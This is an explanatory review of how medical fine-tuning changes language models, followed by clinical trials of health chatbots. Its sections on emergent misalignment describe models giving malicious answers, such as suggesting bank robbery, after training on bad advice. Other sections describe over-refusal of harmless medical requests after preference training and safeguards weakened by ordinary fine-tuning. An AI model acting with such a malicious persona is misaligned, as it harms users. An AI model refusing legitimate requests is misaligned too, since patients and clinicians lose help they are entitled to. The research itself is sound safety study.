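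The case for targeted training is strongest where developers reward a behaviour that general training neglects. For example, Baichuan-M4 leads in questioning simulated patients, although on a test that Baichuan designed. ResidencyRL is better evidence because its developers compared the trained model with its base model and found that it missed fewer critical questions. Specialist models may not keep this advantage, since Google used one of its own general models for ResidencyRL and could add the same training to later ones.

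Cost and privacy are more durable reasons to use specialised models. For a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company and must choose among models it can run itself, MedGemma's 6.8-point lead over Gemma matters more than how far both trail the leading general models. Specialisation can also be inexpensive. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites work in which medical models trained on a carefully selected 1% of the data matched the results of training on the full dataset. It also cites a finding that further pretraining can make a model worse at predicting text from the field it is meant to learn, so a hospital would need to test the result against the original model.

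According to TechTarget, the *Nature Medicine* researchers suggest that hospitals develop models with their own data and use general models alongside them for less sensitive tasks. Their study did not include a hospital's own model, so it provides no direct evidence on how well this would work.

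## Training on some medical requests changes the answers to others

Changes in a model's behaviour spread across subjects much more easily than gains in its knowledge. A few hundred examples of one kind of reply can change how a model answers requests on quite different subjects, for better or worse. Medical training often adds little to what a model knows, and a gain in one specialty may not help in another.

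### Two names for one drug

A helpful model may comply with a request even when it knows enough to see that the request makes no sense. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this by asking models for a letter warning people that a brand-name drug, such as Tylenol, had new side effects and telling them to take the generic, such as acetaminophen, instead. The advice is absurd because the two are the same drug. In an earlier study, the models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly.

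GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fulfilled all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B fulfilled 47 and Llama 3 70B fulfilled 29. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

The researchers then told the models in the prompt that they could refuse and that they should first recall how the two names are related. With these hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason, so they could already spot the problem but did not do so by default.

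To change the default, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 of these requests, paired with answers that larger models had written with both hints in the prompt. Training Llama took less than an hour and would cost under $10 on rented hardware. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% and Llama's from 30% to 99%. The results were similar for requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so the behaviour carried over beyond medicine.

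GPT-4o mini gave the correct reason in 79% of the cancer-drug cases and Llama in 70%. In most refusals, therefore, the model appeared to have noticed that the drugs were the same. In the rest, it may simply have learned to refuse this type of letter.

A test for over-refusal supports that suspicion. Zhongjing's developers did not report how often their model admitted ignorance unnecessarily, but Chen and colleagues tested their models on 20 reasonable requests based on real drug recalls, government announcements and imagined event cancellations. GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 12. The researchers conclude that the training did not cause over-refusal, because the models explained that the requests might be unrealistic. But a pharmacist who needs a notice about a real recall still doesn't get one if the model refuses and explains why. Because there were only 20 cases, Llama's true refusal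 rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

The training set contained only requests that the models should refuse, so it had no examples of when to comply. Adding some valid warnings might have reduced the problem. The models' scores on ten tests of general and medical knowledge barely fell.

### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to many kinds of questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

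Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 questions from one field, such as health, law or car maintenance, with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. They then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A language model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

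Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

Ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so the test partly overlapped with the medical training. That overlap can't explain the whole effect, since training on bad advice about cars or law had a similar effect.

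In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became more misaligned on a test of 240 unfinished sentences. Training on insecure code had done this in only 28% of their runs. However, the test also covers harm and human safety, topics close to the medical training. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, only 7 of the 12 models got worse.

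Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with the overlap by removing test questions from the same field as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If 20% of answers were misaligned before training and 40% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A shift of 1 would mean that every answer was misaligned after training.

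| Model | Average shift | Dangerous content | Anti-human views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.235 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

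These are averages over all the datasets, only one of which was medical, but the models ranked in a similar order on most of them. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from lost competence.

Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which HuatuoGPT-3-27B was built, hardly changed. Medical developers would benefit if it really resists the effect. However, Domingues and colleagues trained only small added components, a method called LoRA, and in this model those components reached the attention mechanism in just 16 of 64 layers. A developer who updates the whole model might see a larger effect.

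Schreiber and Goldstein found that the medical training harmed larger models much more (a correlation of 0.90), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. The first group tested models of up to 671 billion parameters and the second tested models only up to 70 billion, so the effect of size may be clear only among very large models.

Ordinary medical datasets contain errors too, so it matters what share of bad answers is enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues varied the share of subtly wrong health answers in the training data and found mild misalignment at 25%, compared with 75% for insecure code. A reasonably careful medical dataset should have a much smaller share of harmful answers. But an internal warning sign, described below, appeared at 5%, when the models still passed the behavioural test.

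### Why behaviour spreads and facts do not

Wang and colleagues explain the spread through personas. A base model learns to continue text by all kinds of people, including reckless and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes the model write like such a character, because that makes the training answers more likely. The model then also shows the character's other habits. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a harmless parallel, in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they lived in it.

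Wang and colleagues tested their explanation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed such answers.

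The intervention is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but it does not show that personas fully explain it. Domingues and colleagues list two rival accounts, one based on the intentions that the training data implies and the other on the training process itself. Researchers have tested these accounts on different models and datasets, so their results do not settle which is right.

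Schreiber and Goldstein offer an explanation of the second type, that misalignment comes from training for too long. When they trained models on insecure code, they could usually avoid misalignment by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill. Stopping early never worked with medical advice, where misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task, so overtraining does not explain the medical case.

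Other results suggest that the spread has a common cause. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the eight bad behaviours mostly rose together, and a single statistical component accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a few examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt, without any training, made 2% to 17% of answers misaligned. A model can hardly learn a new character from a few examples, so it must already have been capable of the behaviour.

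The same reasoning applies to the drug letters. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reject the false premise when the prompt reminded them to, so a similar model mainly has to learn when to use an ability it already has. Each of the 300 training examples changes the model in roughly the same way, so their effects accumulate.

Facts do not reinforce one another in this way. Learning that Tylenol is acetaminophen does not help a model give the right dose of warfarin, so training on 300 drug facts mostly helps with questions about those facts. This would explain why behaviour spreads further than medical knowledge, but none of these experiments compared the two directly. A fair test would train one copy of a model on 300 refusals and another on 300 unfamiliar facts, then measure how far each kind of training carried over to other questions.

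### Repairing a model with good examples

If a small amount of training can bring out bad behavior in a model, a small amount should also be able to suppress it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on good answers after training on insecure code had misaligned it. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice, even though the health advice was unrelated to code.

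The repair was less complete on a broader set of questions, where some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress the general misalignment more than they undo the original training. Because the experiment started with a model trained on insecure code, it is only indirect evidence that a model trained on bad medical advice would recover as easily.

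Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad data may also limit misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which presents a method for explaining models' internal workings, reports negligible misalignment in two small models trained on bad medical advice and an equal amount of general chat. The paper credits the chat data. But one of the two models was Qwen3-8B, and in earlier work cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, training on medical data misaligned at most 9% of that model's answers, compared with about 42% for Qwen3-32B.

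*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises experiments in which diluting bad training data, or fine-tuning on good data afterwards, hid the resulting misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the training data. A developer who repairs a model trained on bad medical data should therefore test it most thoroughly on medical questions.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), pretraining a model on extra text about well-behaved AI did not prevent it from becoming misaligned when it was later fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The study's three other models, which had seen different amounts of this text, also became misaligned after the same fine-tuning.

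### Teaching models to refuse with DPO and KTO

Developers can also use preference training to strengthen refusals on purpose, but it is hard to do this without making the model refuse everything. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) tried repeated rounds of DPO and a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*.

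DPO needs two answers to the same request. KTO needs only one answer and a mark that says whether it is good or bad. With equal weight on both kinds of mark, its loss is

- good answer: 1 − σ(β · [Δ − z])
- bad answer: 1 − σ(β · [z − Δ])

Here Δ is the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training, as in DPO, and z is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, measured by KL divergence. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point, and z is that reference point. If β is 0.3, Δ is 3 and z is 1, the loss is 0.35 for an answer marked good and 0.65 for one marked bad. Training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, and its effect is strongest when Δ is close to z.

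Nghiem and colleagues used CARES, a collection of about 18,000 synthetic medical requests at four levels of harm. One harmless request asks how to obtain an elderly father's medical records with his consent. A mildly harmful request asks for a blog post that casts doubt on diabetes medicines without openly telling readers to stop taking them. In each round, the model answered the training requests, and a judge labelled every answer as accepting, cautious or refusing. In the main experiment, the judge was the original version of the same model.

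The researchers used the labels to mark answers as desirable or undesirable for KTO. For DPO, they had the original model write a second answer with the opposite behaviour. They trained first with KTO and then with DPO, and used the better of the two versions in the next round.

Their safety score runs from 0 to 1. A model earns a point on a harmless request only if it answers plainly, and on a severely harmful one only if it refuses. A cautious reply earns full credit on mildly harmful requests and half credit on moderately harmful ones. The table shows scores based on GPT-4o mini's judgements. The last two columns use a separate set of 1,000 requests and, for each model, the round that scored best by its own judgements.

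| Model | Score at start | After one round | Best of five rounds | Harmless requests refused or answered cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 19% |
| Meditron-8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 18% |

Meditron-8B, a medical model, improved by 42% in a single round, but its rate of unnecessary caution or refusal rose from 17% to 79%. Only about 22% of the requests in CARES are harmless, so a model that refused everything would score 0.78. Meditron scored only slightly higher, at 0.81. Llama-3B's result is far more useful because the model scored nearly as high while still answering most harmless requests plainly. Mistral hardly changed.

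The choice of judge made a large difference. When Llama-3B judged Meditron's answers instead of Meditron itself, the selected version scored 0.69 and mishandled only 19% of harmless requests. Another version of Llama-3B, fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4o mini's labels, was a worse judge. The Meditron version it selected mishandled 9% of harmless requests by its own estimate, but 46% according to GPT-4o mini. With this fine-tuned judge, Mistral reached a safety score of 0.80, but its rate of unnecessary caution or refusal rose to 33%.

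Nghiem and colleagues write that KTO generally did better than DPO, but their tables suggest otherwise for the models that judged themselves. By GPT-4o mini's labels, the DPO step improved the combined measure of safety and helpfulness in 12 of 20 rounds and lowered it in 3. DPO did harm when the original Llama-3B judged Meditron. From the second round on, it raised Meditron's safety score by about 0.06 but increased the share of harmless requests that Meditron mishandled from about 20% to 50%. Because DPO always started from the KTO version, the experiment doesn't show how either method would do alone.

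The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of harmful requests. The model's answers to harmless requests also need closer study before a hospital uses it, because a patient who asks frankly about an overdose or a controlled drug may use much the same words as someone with bad intentions.

### Does ordinary medical training weaken safeguards?

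Most medical developers train on advice they believe to be good, but fine-tuning on harmless material can still make a model more likely to fulfil dangerous requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 2 and Mistral succeeded more often after training on school mathematics, film reviews or code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models with the standard design.

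Nghiem and colleagues provide a rare medical comparison. Before any safety training, Meditron-8B, a version of Llama-8B further trained on medical text, scored 0.57, while Llama-8B scored 0.63. With 2,000 test requests, this gap is too large to be chance. The researchers describe Meditron before safety training as prone to answering even harmful requests, which suggests that medical training had weakened its safeguards somewhat. But this is only one pair of models, and the score also depends on how they treat harmless requests.

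Experiments with good advice are more reassuring. Correct health answers caused no misalignment in GPT-4o. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained their eight models on good answers to the same questions, and for the other they used secure code. The average shift was −0.023, a slight improvement, and for dangerous content it was −0.016. These were short LoRA training runs on a few thousand examples, whereas medical developers often use hundreds of thousands.

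The evidence points to a small loss of safeguards in some models and none in others. This is far less than the damage from training on deliberately bad advice, but it could still matter in a product with millions of users.

One proposed reason for the loss is that safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply and a small share of the model's parameters, so later training easily overwrites it (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weaken safety the most. Medical answers often list symptoms and treatments, but the experiments on harmless data described here did not test whether medical lists have this effect.

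The source of the answers may also matter. The good advice that left GPT-4o unharmed came from GPT-4o itself, so training on it probably preserved the model's usual caution. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps. Answers distilled from a model might protect a medical model's safeguards better than doctors' brief replies, even where the doctors' advice is more accurate. Developers could test this by training the same model on each kind of data and comparing its refusals of harmful and harmless requests before and after.

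## From test conversations to real patients

A model with good medical knowledge can still fail to help a patient who leaves out the main symptom or ignores the reply. Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, estimates that the Chinese assistant Doubao now handles over 20 million health consultations a day, about twice the number of daily visits to all of China's hospitals, Yicai reports. Doubao is a general model, and trials with real users have mostly tested general models too.

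### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

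Participants in three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
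|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

After their conversations, participants in all three groups that used a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants who used a model chose the right action in less than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

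The study took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. GPT-5 and then GPT-6 Astra have since replaced GPT-4o, which scored zero on HealthBench Hard. A current model would probably choose the right action more often. But even the 2024 models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the facts, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain their users' poor results. On that measure, a newer model could help mainly by getting more facts from the user and explaining its answer better.

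### Where the exchange broke down

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

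Information was also lost in passing from the models to the participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. But the control group had the same scenarios and pay, so low motivation does not easily explain why the groups with a model did worse at naming conditions.

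Two common kinds of test failed to predict these results. The researchers picked 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and models sometimes scored over 80% on the questions matched to a scenario that fewer than 20% of their users got right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model told to play the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. The simulated users were also far too uniform, choosing the right action either every time or never for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

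Baichuan and Google built more elaborate simulated patients for training, and these may behave more realistically. But this kind of consultation training mainly addresses the first breakdown, because it teaches a model to ask for missing facts. Patients who cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one need a different remedy, such as a reply with one clear next step.

### Teaching the users, or letting the model lead

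Teaching patients how to use a chatbot can solve some of the problem without changing the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces the same chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini. They first offered half of them short lessons on skills such as starting and steering a conversation. Assessors who did not know which people had received the lessons then rated how well each person's side of the conversation showed awareness of their own health needs. The average rating was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

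Participants' ratings of their own awareness hardly differed, at 3.79 and 3.72, so people without the lessons apparently did not notice what they were missing. The paper mentions RLHF in passing, but the development process it describes is mostly prompt engineering, which means refining the written instructions given to a model. Both groups used the same chatbot, so the difference between them comes from the lessons, not from model training.

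Another approach is to have the model interview the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. It followed instructions through several phases, and before offering possible diagnoses it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient's corrections.

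AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, as recorded in the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

A doctor watched every chat by video and could have stopped it, but never needed to. The same doctor then corrected any errors with the patient, so the study does not show how patients would have acted if they had heard only from AMIE. The clinicians also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded patients with mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who had only a phone to chat on.

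### PreA: a chatbot before the specialist

The largest of these hospital trials tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Many patients in China go to a hospital without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter. PreA asks about the patient's problem, suggests one to three possible diagnoses and some tests, and writes a report for the specialist.

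Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. The analysis covered 2,069 of them, seen by 111 specialists. For control patients, the specialist received a report with only age and sex.

| Measure | Without PreA | With PreA, used alone |
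|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| Doctors' rating of the report's help in coordinating care (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report, compared with 4 seconds for the control report, which reduced the saving in their total time to about 24%. Patients spent more time overall because the chat took three and a half minutes. Help from staff made no significant difference to any of the three measures, which suggests that most patients could use the chatbot by themselves.

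In an outside commentary, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) considers the consultation time the most reliable result. Basu's main objection is that the other two results are ratings by people who were not blinded, since patients knew whether they had used PreA and doctors could easily recognise its reports. Almost any structured report would also seem more helpful than a slip listing only age and sex. Basu also notes that the trial did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits and adverse events. Shorter consultations help the queue move faster, but patients may have lost something important because the consultations lasted only four minutes to begin with.

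PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, which its developers shaped with prompts and additional software, so the trial is evidence about a well-designed interview and report, not about medical fine-tuning. Other kinds of chatbot can save time too. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, 43 patients got information before a CT scan from a chatbot that looked up its answers. Their median consultation afterwards took 120 seconds, compared with 195 for patients who saw only a doctor. But the doctors were rated higher for easing patients' concerns, at 8.30 out of 10 against 6.46 for the chatbot.

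### What local consultations taught the model

Tao and colleagues tested fine-tuning in a simulation before the trial. They had developed PreA with patients, carers, health workers and doctors, who tried it and criticised its replies. The researchers then recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres, and fine-tuned a copy of PreA on the transcripts. Both versions interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the resulting reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them.

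| Part of the report | PreA | PreA fine-tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version left out a needed diagnosis in 30.0% of cases and needed tests in 39.3%. It also skipped basic details such as age and sex, and copied the doctors' unfriendly tone. The omissions explain only part of the drop, because even if every report without a diagnosis got the lowest possible score, the others would have averaged only about 3.1.

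The fine-tuned version had learned from hurried doctors, whose average consultation times ranged from about one and a half to four minutes across the provinces. The transcripts also left out what doctors learned by examining patients. In 39.1% of the 110 similar consultations that Li and colleagues collected for their own study, the clinician examined the patient, for instance by listening to the chest. A model trained only on the transcripts may learn to move on without asking the question that would replace the examination. Tao and colleagues add that fine-tuning takes priority over prompts, so wherever the two conflicted, the doctors' habits overrode the instructions that patients and staff had helped to write.

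Both versions of the chatbot had gone through the design process with users, and only one was also fine-tuned on raw local dialogues. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by that fine-tuning, although Tao and colleagues present it as a comparison between designing a chatbot with its users and training it on local data. To measure the benefit of the design process, they would have needed to test plain GPT-4o mini as well. They had also refined PreA on 300 other simulated patients from the same collection, which may have given it an advantage that fine-tuning then weakened. Basu treats the result as a hypothesis and notes that it is evidence against naive training on raw local data, not against all training on data.

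HuatuoGPT's results support that reading, since doctors' replies seemed to improve its consultations once a language model had rewritten them. A third version of PreA, trained on rewritten transcripts, would have helped to show whether real dialogues are poor training data in any form or only when raw.

### Therabot's three sets of training data

The developers of Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had similar trouble with real conversations. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) describes their first attempt, which used posts from online forums. When asked for help with depression, the model replied that it did not want to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over, because it had learned to talk like the people seeking help. The team next tried transcripts of psychotherapy sessions filmed for teaching. From these, the model learned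 to offer brief encouragement and to trace the user's problems to a parent, usually by the fifth question. The team then decided to create its own training data.

The finished chatbot was tested on 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by 51% on average among those with depression. Unlike the trials of AMIE and PreA, this one measured a health outcome from a model trained for a clinical purpose. It does not show how much the training contributed, because no group used the same app with a model that lacked this training. Some of the benefit may have come from having something to write to at any hour.

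### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

Clinicians also ignore good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. For about half of the officers, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The developers had given it prompts based on Kenya's guidelines but no medical fine-tuning.

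Expert reviewers judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert messages to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officers' decision on whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%.

Officers with the tool wrote better notes and had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. But they could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the better notes may not reflect better thinking.

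The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore help a little or not at all.

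The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients. Giving a model medical training would probably make less difference to patients than using a model at all, so a trial comparing a medically trained model with its base model might need to be even larger.
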